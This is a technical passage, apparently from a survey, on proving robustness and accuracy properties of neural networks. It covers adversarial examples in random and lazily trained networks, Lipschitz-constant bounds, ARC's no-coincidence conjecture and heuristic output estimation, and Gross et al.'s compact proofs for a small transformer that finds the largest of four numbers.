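Near $x$, the network is close to a linear function whose gradient has 3,072 components of broadly similar size. Random flips raise the output about as often as they lower it, so most of their effects cancel. Eight well-chosen flips all move the output in the same direction, but they leave the other 3,064 entries unchanged. The gradient step changes every entry slightly in the right direction, so many small effects add up.

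So a network can have the low sensitivity that De Palma and colleagues proved and still have adversarial examples at a relative distance of $1/\sqrt d$. Their result already implies that the fraction of bits an attacker has to flip shrinks as $d$ grows, from 0.55% at 784 bits to 0.25% at 3,072.

### False claims and true claims that are costly to prove

Suppose an engineer wants a proof that no change of length 2 alters a random network's answer on an input of CIFAR-10 size. The calculation above shows that this claim is false for about 95% of networks. A false claim has no proof of any length in any sound format, so a verifier that fails to find one is working correctly. Verification at this radius is usually easy, because one gradient step usually finds an adversarial example, which is a short proof that the network is not robust.

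By contrast, for some of the zero networks that encode formulas, the claim is true but probably very hard to prove. The adversarial-example theorems concern only false claims, so they give no reason to expect such difficulty.

At smaller radii, robustness claims about random networks are usually true. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for wide networks of almost any architecture and an input of length of order $\sqrt d$, the distance from the input to the nearest change of class is with high probability at least of order 1, up to logarithmic factors. The single gradient step is therefore close to the best possible attack. This bound holds for most draws of the weights, but it does not imply that a particular network has a short certificate for its own smaller radius.

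A function can have nearby adversarial examples and still have short robustness proofs. The random linear function $w \cdot x$ is as fragile as the random networks, but no perturbation shorter than the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary can change the sign of its output, and computing that distance, $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|$, is all the proof requires.

The distinction matters when people judge how hard trained networks are to verify. Suppose a verifier fails to certify 40 of 100 images, and an attack finds adversarial examples within the stated radius for 35 of them. Only the other five could be evidence of long proofs, and the attack may have missed adversarial examples for those too.

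Random networks have low sensitivity, but this does not make them robust to perturbations of a few percent of the input's norm. The argument from simplicity therefore runs into difficulty with these networks before the question of proof length arises.

### Networks trained near their starting weights

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. The answer is known for lazy training, in which a wide network fits its training data although each neuron's weights hardly change. This is possible because, in a two-layer network with $k$ neurons and the factor $1/\sqrt k$ in front, moving every weight vector by $C/\sqrt k$ can change the output by as much as $C$ on an input of length 1. Many theorems that guarantee good predictions after gradient descent assume lazy training.

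*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) proves that two-layer ReLU networks still have adversarial examples in the lazy regime, where every weight vector stays within $C/\sqrt k$ of its starting value. For any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, one gradient step of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ changes the answer of every such network. The theorem holds however training chose the weights within that range, so it covers adversarial training too. The proof shows that training in this range changes the on-off state of only about $\sqrt k$ of the $k$ neurons on a given input, so most of the random initial gradient remains. The width must lie between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$, so here, too, the theorem has little bearing on networks of practical size.

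Experiments gave similar results at smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST images, at resolutions from 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped training if any weight vector moved too far. All the networks had test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that changed a network's answer shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, and it was larger when they let the weights move further.

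Lazy training also leaves the weights almost as unstructured as they were at the start. In one of these experiments, the network had 784 inputs and 100,000 neurons, and $C$ was 10. Each weight vector started with a length of about 28 and could move by at most 0.03. The singular values of a random matrix of this size lie between about 288 and 344, and the changes to all the weight vectors together can shift each singular value by at most 10. The trained matrix therefore still has full rank, with all 784 singular values of similar size. Although the network has learned an easy task almost perfectly, the proof method for low-rank first layers, which counts activation patterns, does not help here.

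Robustness can improve once the weights move further. Wang and colleagues also ran adversarial training with 784 inputs, perturbations of length 0.2 and images of length 1. When the weight vectors had to stay within about $25/\sqrt k$ of their starting values, accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero. For $k = 1{,}000$ neurons, that limit is 0.8, less than 3% of the length of a weight vector. When the weights could move slightly further, training produced networks that resisted every PGD attack in the test. This shows that the vulnerability of lazily trained networks need not extend far from the starting weights, although resisting these attacks does not certify that a network is robust.

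In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) analysed wide networks that learn quadratic functions from unlimited data. They found that lazy training can make robustness worse if the random initial weights have the wrong scale, and they identified settings in which robustness can only fall as test error improves. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow can converge to fragile networks on nearly orthogonal data, so moving far from the initial weights does not guarantee robustness either.

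## Properties that hold for almost every random network but lack a proof for a given one

Theorems show that wide random networks are almost always robust to small enough changes in the input. Such a theorem limits the fraction of random draws that are exceptions, but certifying a particular network requires a proof that it is not one of them. The Lipschitz constant is a useful example for measuring this gap, because researchers now know its size for random networks almost exactly.

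### How far a random network can stretch a distance

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons each. The output weights are standard Gaussian numbers and all other weights are Gaussian with variance $2/N$. With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant lies with high probability between $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$ and $C\sqrt d$, where $C$ does not depend on the size of the network. For deeper networks, the lower bound is $\sqrt d/4$, provided that $N$ is at least of order $dL^2$ and the biases have symmetric distributions. The upper bound,

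$$C\,(3\sqrt2)^L \sqrt{d\,\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}},$$

grows exponentially with depth.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, removed the exponential. For networks without biases, they proved upper and lower bounds that both have the form

$$\text{constant} \times \sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}.$$

Depth therefore hardly matters, because the factor $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.8 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred. The theorem requires very wide layers, with $N$ at least of order $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 100 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is about 330 million neurons per layer if the unspecified constant is 1. With random biases from a fixed Gaussian distribution, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound is of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N})$.

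The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the scale of the weights. In the standard He initialization, a weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Geuchen and colleagues note that all their bounds shrink by a factor of $\sqrt d$ under this initialization, so the Lipschitz constant of a wide network with ten hidden layers is of order 1, regardless of the number of inputs.

### The norm product for one network

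Now take one particular draw and compute its norm-product bound. A large square matrix with He initialization has a spectral norm close to $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. Ten such layers give

$$(2\sqrt2)^{10} = 32{,}768.$$

Dirksen and colleagues' theorem requires far fewer inputs than neurons per layer, so it does not cover a network whose layers are all square. To compare its bound with the norm product, we can add a first layer that maps a small number of inputs to the full width, with weights of variance $2/N$. This layer's norm is about $\sqrt2$, which raises the product to about 46,000. By the theorem, all the layers before the output together have a Lipschitz constant below some fixed number if they are wide enough. Up to that constant factor, the norm product is tens of thousands of times too large, and each further layer multiplies the excess by 2.83.

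The excess arises because the layers of a random network are not aligned. A random ReLU layer with these weights preserves the squared length of its input on average. It stretches by a factor of 2.83 only along special directions, and the output of one random layer is unlikely to lie along the special directions of the next. Random networks are at the opposite extreme from the deep linear networks of Ji and Telgarsky, where training aligned the layers and made the norm product exact.

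A better certificate would need another method. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, but Dirksen and colleagues list several algorithms that bound it from above. One of them, LipSDP, runs in polynomial time and uses semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming to matrices. But neither Dirksen and colleagues nor Geuchen and colleagues name an efficient method that provably comes close to the true value on a given random network.

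### A union over patterns that nobody checks

Each activation pattern has its own gradient, which a checker can compute exactly, and the Lipschitz constant is at most the length of the longest gradient over all patterns that occur. Geuchen and colleagues prove that if $N > d+2$, the number of patterns is at most

$$\left(\frac{eN}{d+1}\right)^{L(d+1)}.$$

With 10 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this is about $10^{263}$.

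The proof covers all of these patterns without examining them individually. It fixes every layer except the last. For a given pattern and a direction in which the input moves, the fixed layers turn the direction into a vector $y$, and the slope of the output is the inner product of $y$ with the random output weights. This is a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\|y\|$, so it exceeds $t\|y\|$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. For $m$ patterns, the probability that any slope exceeds its own threshold is at most $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$, which is small once $t$ is somewhat above $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. For $m = 10^{263}$, that is about 35. The proof thus covers $10^{263}$ patterns with a bound only about 35 times the typical slope for a single one. The full argument also needs a grid of directions, which adds little here, and it replaces the union bound with a sharper version called Dudley's inequality.

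This argument does not prove the bound for a given network. The network's output weights are fixed, so each of the $10^{263}$ slopes is either above the bound or below it. The factor $e^{-t^2/2}$ measures how common large slopes are across other choices of output weights. To prove the bound for this network, a prover must check the patterns one by one or find an argument that covers many of them at once.

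Dirksen and colleagues show that the gradient changes little between nearby inputs. They use results about how random hyperplanes divide space instead of counting patterns. But those results also hold only with high probability over the weights.

A bound can cover many activation patterns at once by letting every ReLU switch on or off freely, whether or not any input produces the combination, but this makes the bound loose. Consider a network with $d = 100$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N = 10{,}000$ neurons, with weights scaled as in Geuchen and colleagues' paper. At a typical input the gradient has length about $\sqrt d = 10$, and the norm-product bound is about 156. If the neurons may switch freely, one can pick a direction and turn on exactly the neurons that raise the output along it, which gives a slope of about $\sqrt{2N}/\pi = 45$. Any bound that ignores which patterns are possible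 must be at least this large, and this minimum grows with $\sqrt N$, while the true Lipschitz constant depends only on $\sqrt d$. A tight certificate for a wide network must therefore include a proof that most combinations of active neurons never occur.

### An analogy from compressed sensing

Compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, has a similar gap, and there researchers have evidence about how hard it is to close. Let $A$ be a matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, where $M < N$. It has the restricted isometry property (RIP) with sparsity $s$ and distortion $\delta$ if

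$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|x\|^2$$

for every vector $x$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. A matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/M$ almost certainly has this property for $s$ up to about $\delta^2 M/\ln N$. The usual proof is again a union bound. For any particular choice of $s$ columns, failure is so unlikely that the probability stays small even after adding it up over all choices.

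*Average-case hardness of RIP certification* (Wang, Berthet and Plan, 2016) defines a certifier as an algorithm that never accepts a matrix without the property and accepts at least two thirds of random matrices. A simple certifier computes the inner products of all pairs of columns. If the columns have length close to 1 and no inner product exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, the distortion at sparsity $s$ is at most about $s\mu$. In a random matrix the largest inner product is of order $\sqrt{\ln N/M}$, so this bound stays below $\delta$ only for $s$ up to about $\delta\sqrt{M/\ln N}$. If we ignore $\delta$ and the constants, a random matrix with a million rows and ten million columns has the property up to a sparsity of about 62,000, but the simple certifier can prove it only up to about 250.

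Wang and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time certifier does much better, assuming that unusually dense parts of a random graph are hard to detect. Their result requires the distortion to shrink towards zero. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) covers any fixed distortion between 0 and 1. It estimates that a certifier needs time $N^{s^2/M}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which matches the best known algorithm.

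Ding and colleagues alter a random matrix so that it shrinks one hidden sparse vector almost to nothing. The altered matrix lacks the property, so a certifier has to reject it while accepting most unaltered ones, and can therefore tell the two kinds apart. They prove that low-degree polynomials in the matrix entries cannot do this. They also conjecture, though only informally, that other fast algorithms cannot do it either.

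These results are only an analogy for neural networks. Neither paper deals with networks or translates RIP certification into a problem about Lipschitz constants. Both results also limit how fast an algorithm can find a certificate, so a random matrix might still have a short one that is hard to find. Wang and colleagues compare their problem to refuting random logic formulas, which is closer to our subject because Soltanalian's construction turns such formulas into networks. But the weights of those networks come from the formula and are not independent Gaussian numbers.

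### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some researchers expect that very unlikely properties do have short explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. ARC looks for explanations of neural networks that an algorithm can use, even if no human can understand them.

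Let a reversible circuit $C$ map $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The property $P(C)$ is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would violate the property with probability $2^{-n}$, so we would expect $2^n$ violations, and the probability of none would be about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n = 10$ that is less than $10^{-440}$. The conjecture states that some polynomial-time algorithm $V$, given a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

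- For every circuit with the property, $V$ accepts some advice of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, $V$ accepts no advice.

ARC points out that the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if 99% were replaced with 100%. The weaker version has to let $V$ accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Whether an input ending in $n$ zeros violates the property then depends only on its middle $n$ bits. Each of their $2^n$ possible settings leads to a violation with probability about $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of violating settings is about 1, and the property holds with probability about $1/e$. $V$ must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, but the only advice available may be that the first $n$ bits do not change. The same advice fits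 the circuits that lack the property, so $V$ would accept those too. Accepted advice is therefore evidence that the property is plausible, but not a certificate, which would rule out every exception.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, October 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks. The networks have $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs, layers of width $n$, depth proportional to $\log n$, Gaussian weights and tanh activations. The property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. The two conditions on $V$ stay the same. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

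They chose tanh because the networks should behave like random functions. They show that in wide, deep networks with suitably scaled weights, the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh satisfies this condition, while ReLU does not but would if $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ were subtracted from its every output. So the conjecture concerns random networks that lack the bias towards simple functions found by Valle Pérez and colleagues and by De Palma and colleagues.

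The neural version seems to need a small repair as written. For any given input, each of the $n$ outputs is negative with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the probability that all are negative, which violates the property, is $2^{-n}$. Across the $2^n$ inputs, the average number of violations is therefore exactly 1. If outputs on different inputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have no violation, and $V$ could not accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Even without independence, because the average is 1, at least 99% of networks can have a violation only if nearly all of them have exactly one. Using only the first $n/2$ outputs would raise the average to $2^{n/2}$ and make the property as rare as the conjecture requires.

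### Estimating an average without samples

ARC has had more concrete success with a different question, which asks for the average output of a network instead of a bound on every output. The usual method is to run random inputs through the network and average the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published a method in May 2026 that reads the weights and runs no inputs at all. (An MLP is a fully connected network of the kind discussed here.)

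With one hidden layer and standard Gaussian inputs, the answer is a formula. The input to neuron $j$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|w_j\|$, its ReLU has mean $\|w_j\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the network's average output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j a_j \|w_j\|.$$

In the first hidden layer, the formula is exact for any weights, so the calculation is a proof. In the second hidden layer, each neuron adds up many ReLU outputs that depend on one another and are not Gaussian, so the formula no longer applies.

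Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants up to some order $K$. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian. A weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact rule. The method expands each activation function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs, and drops all but the leading terms. It adds corrections for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, since these do not become small in wide networks. When Wu and colleagues left out the corrections, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

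They proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method reaches a small enough target error in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width and $\varepsilon$ the error. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. They ran the experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, comparing mean squared errors at equal computing cost:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method against sampling |
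|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | worse once $K$ reaches 4 |

The method is also good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a neuron's input exceeds 3 in a network with four hidden layers. With the compute needed for about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

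### Why an accurate estimate is not a proof

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the error averaged over random weights. For a particular network, the estimate could be far off, and the method does not indicate when this happens. Sampling is stronger in this one respect, because its error bound holds for every network whose output has a known variance, and only the choice of samples is random.

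This is because the method can drop terms without proving a bound on them. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes such estimators as chains of heuristic assumptions, for example that two quantities are independent or that a distribution is Gaussian, which need no rigorous justification. If an assumption fails, ARC expects that someone could point out the structure responsible and improve the estimate. A proof, however, has to bound every dropped term for the given network. With random signs, most of those terms cancel, but a worst-case bound does not capture this cancellation, as happened with interval bounds for random layers.

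Even an exact average would not settle a claim about all inputs. A network that breaks a safety property on a region of probability $10^{-30}$ has almost the same average as one that never breaks it, but only the second meets the requirement for a robustness certificate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims to match sampling on every network, including trained ones, given advice about the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle and requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it does not define formally. For example, suppose a network with $n$ input bits outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and the available explanation predicts an average of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic one should estimate it as $100/2^n$, because the explanation gives no reason for the other inputs to behave like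 those hundred.

So far the guarantees cover only random weights. Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because partly trained weights are no longer random. For such networks, they suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. An estimator could then use the random part's average effect, but a certificate would have to bound its worst-case effect, even if we fully understood the structured part.

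## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) split a trained network into a structured part and a noisy remainder, and measured how much each part adds to the length of a proof. Their experiment is the closest direct test of the argument from simplicity because it combines ordinary training, a function with a very short description, weights close to rank one, and proofs whose lengths they counted.

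### From four numbers to 64 scores

The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, each on 384,000 random sequences, fewer than 2.5% of the $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million possible ones. Across all possible sequences, the copies were right 99.92% of the time on average.

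This transformer has no ReLUs. It represents each number by a vector with 32 entries, and a single attention layer then gives each of the four positions a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Apart from small terms that depend on position, three 64×64 matrices describe everything the network computes. Write $t_1, \dots, t_4$ for the input numbers and $q = t_4$ for the last one. The weight on position $i$ is

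$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{A_{q,t_i}/\sqrt{32}}}{\sum_j e^{A_{q,t_j}/\sqrt{32}}},$$

and the scores for the 64 possible answers are

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^4 \alpha_i\, C_{t_i} + D_q,$$

where $C_t$ and $D_q$ are rows of matrices $C$ and $D$. The network's answer is the number with the highest score. The attention matrix $A$ sets the weights, the copying matrix $C$ converts each input number into scores, and the direct matrix $D$ adds a contribution from the last number alone. The network does not store these matrices. Each is a product of smaller ones, and $A$ is a product of four, with sizes 64×32, 32×32, 32×32 and 32×64.

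### What training produced

The attention matrix is almost exactly rank one. Its largest singular value averages about 7,800 across the 151 copies, and the next largest about 13. The dominant component hardly depends on the last number $q$ and rises steadily with $t$. Increasing $t$ by 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives nearly all the attention.

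The highest score in row $t$ of the copying matrix belongs to the answer $t$, except in the first few rows. Those rows rarely matter, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences. The entries of the direct matrix are small.

In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 5, the weights on 12 and 5 are negligible, and 40 receives 3.4 times the weight of 39, so 40 gets about 77% of the weight and 39 gets about 23%. A diagonal entry of $C$ exceeds the other entries in its row by about 22 on average. With typical entries, the answer 40 therefore scores higher than the answer 39 by about $0.77 \times 22 - 0.23 \times 22 \approx 12$.

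### How to measure a proof

Gross and colleagues wanted to certify that the network's average accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences is at least some number $b$. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a program that reads the weights and outputs $b$. The second is a mathematical argument, written once by hand, that for any weights, the program's output never exceeds the true accuracy. The certificate for a particular network is the record of running the program on its weights.

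They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this run, and its quality by how close $b$ comes to the true accuracy. The length does not include the time spent finding the proof. The argument is about exact real numbers, while the program uses rounded ones. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap, but they have not closed it.

A longer proof can guarantee a higher accuracy without any understanding of the network. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, and running the network on half of the sequences can prove that it is at least 50%. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the experiment tests whether understanding the network gives proofs with better accuracy bounds for their length.

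### Every sequence or every triple

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers. It requires no knowledge of how the network works, gives the exact accuracy, and takes about $2^{47}$ operations. There are $64^k$ sequences of $k$ numbers, so the number of operations grows exponentially with $k$.

The cubic proof replaces most sequences with simpler ones. A sequence is pure if it contains only its maximum, its last number and at most one other number. The sequence 12, 7, 40, 5 is not pure, but 12, 12, 40, 5 and 7, 7, 40, 5 are. Gross and colleagues proved a version of this rule: the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every pure sequence that has the same maximum and last number and uses only numbers from the original.

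The rule relies on the fact that a weighted average is most extreme when all the weight is on the most extreme value. Without limits on the weights, this is useless, because the worst case puts no weight on the maximum and the proof would guarantee an accuracy of 0%. The argument therefore has to limit the weights to ones that the attention matrix could roughly produce, and most of the work went into finding limits that are both valid and quick to compute.

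There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number. The program multiplies out the three matrices once, along with the position terms, and then does a short calculation for each combination. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The guaranteed accuracy averages 95.3%. The proof loses 4.6 percentage points because it treats groups of sequences together. If one pure sequence fails its check, every sequence that depends on it counts as an error, even those the network gets right. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers.

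Gross told Filan that this strategy requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by giving its weight to a single number. The strategy treats everything else as error.

The saving grows with longer lists. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, more than any computer could do. The cubic proof takes about $2^{29}$ and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average. Its length is proportional to $v^3k^2$, where $v$ is the number of different input values. These networks therefore have short proofs of a somewhat weaker claim about their accuracy, but the only known proof of their exact accuracy is exponentially long.

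### Below the cubic proof

To avoid any loop over triples of numbers, the remaining 100 strategies make three further simplifications, each of which lowers the accuracy they can guarantee. They take about $2^{21}$ operations, and the best of them guarantees 70.2% accuracy on average.

One simplification relies on small numbers receiving little weight. For each maximum, the proof sets a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treats all numbers at least that far below the maximum as if they were the single worst one. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the worst row of $C$ typically favours some wrong answer by about 43. The low weight reduces this to about 1.1 at three steps below the maximum and about 0.3 at four. The maximum's own row usually favours the right answer by at least 7, so the network still gives the right answer.

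If another number lies inside the gap, the proof can't show that the model's answer is correct, so it counts the sequence as an error. This happens for about 6.9% of sequences. Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, but a certificate can list the gaps, so verifying it only requires checking that they work.

A second simplification handles the direct matrix separately. The exact calculation adds $D_q$ to the copying scores for every pair of maximum and last number. The shorter proof first finds the worst case of $D_q$ over all last numbers, then adds it to the copying scores, so it can combine two worst cases that never occur together.

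The last simplification is of the same kind, but Gross and colleagues found a way to recover much of the loss. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$, but there is time to consider only two variables at once. Let $f$ be roughly $y$ and $g$ roughly $-y$, each with an error of at most 0.1, and let $y$ range from 0 to 10. The true sum is never below −0.2. Minimising the two functions separately gives about −10, because it sets $y = 0$ in one and $y = 10$ in the other. Their "mean+diff" trick averages $g$ over $z$ and moves this average, which depends only on $y$, into $f$ before minimising. The terms in $y$ then cancel, and the bound is at worst −0.4. Without the trick, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

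### What the low rank contributes

Some of the shorter proofs also use the fact that $A$ is nearly rank one. They compute its dominant component exactly and bound the rest, without multiplying out the four factors. They can treat the direct matrix $D$ the same way. The table gives the average results from Gross and colleagues. The proofs in the last column use no extra tricks, and the low-rank ones bound the remainders using only singular values.

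| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Without the tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | – |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | – |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank $A$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | 28.4% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank $D$ | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% | 0.0003% |
| Sub-cubic, both low-rank | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% | 0.0003% |
| Cheapest bound on leftovers of $A$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | – |
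| Cheapest bounds on leftovers of $A$ and $D$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% | – |

With the tricks, the low-rank approximation of $A$ keeps 96% of the sub-cubic guarantee, and approximating both $A$ and $D$ keeps 87%. Without the tricks, approximating $A$ keeps 40%, and any proof that also approximates $D$ guarantees practically nothing. The 0.0003% figure corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, presumably sequences of four equal numbers, for which the weights don't matter.

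Measured by operation count, replacing $A$ with a low-rank approximation did not shorten the proof at all. In theory, it reduces the number of operations in this step from about $v^2d$ to $vd^2$, where $d$ is the width of the vectors. With $v = 64$ and $d = 32$, that is a factor of two, and the extra bookkeeping cancels it out. The reduction would be larger in a language model, where $v$ might be 50,000 and $d$ a thousand.

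Even then, the full proof would be about as long as before, because Gross and colleagues found no fast way to bound the copying matrix $C$. All their proofs multiply it out, which takes on the order of $v^2d$ operations. The matrix cannot be close to rank one, because every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector. The highest score in a row could then fall in only two places, and the network could return only two different answers. Copying is a very simple function, but it needs weights with more structure than a single direction. Nobody has explained how these networks fit 64 distinguishable numbers into 32 dimensions.

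The 151 copies offer some support for the argument from simplicity. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for copies whose attention matrix was closer to rank one. For proofs that bound the remainder of $A$ by singular values, the guarantee was about two percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest. This ratio explained about 40% of the variation in the guarantee.

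### Structureless noise

The leftovers are structureless noise, like what remains of the random initialization in a deep linear network. Gross and colleagues used the attention matrix to measure how much such noise weakens a proof when small errors combine.

They removed the one or two largest components from each of the four factors of $A$, leaving a remainder of each. All the products that involve a removed component have rank one, so a proof can evaluate them exactly with little computation. The only other term is the product of the four remainders. Only differences between entries in the same row of $A$ affect the weights, so the proof needs an upper bound on the largest such difference in this term.

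In the copy they studied most closely, the true value is 1.85. The main component of $A$ separates neighbouring numbers by about 7, so the error is equivalent to shifting a number by a quarter of a step, which hardly ever changes the answer. Gross thinks that deleting the error altogether would slightly improve the network. To find the true value, however, a program has to multiply out the four remainders, and the low-rank proof was supposed to avoid that. The cheaper bounds are much worse:

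| How the proof bounds the difference | Bound | Equivalent shift, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, then add absolute values | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Add absolute values at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

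The bound of 43 is a norm-product bound, and the remainders are not aligned well enough to make it tight. The bound of 97 adds up absolute values, as interval bound propagation does. A proof that uses it cannot rule out that a number 14 below the maximum receives as much weight as the maximum, so the guarantee drops to about 30%. The bound of 2,732 is larger than the whole range of attention scores, so it guarantees nothing.

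The real remainders behave much like random matrices. The bound of 97 is about 52 times the true value, or a factor of 3.7 for each of the three multiplications. For random matrices with 32 hidden dimensions, the formula for random linear layers gives a similar factor of $0.8\sqrt{32} \approx 4.5$.

The noise has some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced every entry of the remainders with a random one of the same size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The trained network's 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for larger numbers, perhaps because a large maximum tends to be further from the next-largest number in the input, so training did less to suppress errors there.

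At this size, a proof can multiply the matrices directly, and Filan asked Gross why anyone would avoid doing so. Gross agreed that the multiplication would be feasible even in large language models. But real networks have nonlinear layers between the matrices, so a proof would have to consider every way the noise could switch those nonlinearities, which can take as much computation as running the network on every input. The transformer in the experiment has no such layers between the factors of $A$, so it is an easier case.

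### Does a better explanation give a shorter proof?

Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide an understanding of the network. They measure understanding by counting unexplained dimensions, the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour once a proof's structural assumptions are in place. Brute force makes no such assumptions, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, which leaves about $2^{30}$ unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ and the sub-cubic ones $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were shorter, and the researchers did not understand the parts of the network for which they could not shorten a proof, above all the copying matrix.

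Across all the proofs, though, those that used more understanding of the network tended to give weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. An explanation that replaces $A$ with one direction leaves out part of what $A$ does, and this weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, however, explanations that fit the network better gave stronger guarantees.

Proof length is therefore a useful test of explanations, even for people who do not need the guarantee. Many published explanations of networks are persuasive stories that do not have to be complete. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four methods of explaining networks against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they address many of those criteria. Gross also told Filan that if a powerful AI system has to explain another network,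 it cannot produce a short proof with a tight bound just by writing something that sounds right.

The proofs are more limited as guarantees. The cubic proof leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences uncovered, and the network could in principle fail on all of them. Testing 10,000 random sequences gives a much better estimate of average accuracy. Unlike sampling, though, the proof rules out errors on every sequence in the cases that pass, even if an adversary chooses among them.

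### The case for giving up proof

ARC, which funded the experiment, drew a more radical conclusion from it. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published with the results in 2024, Jacob Hilton writes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal because "the notion of proof is too strict".

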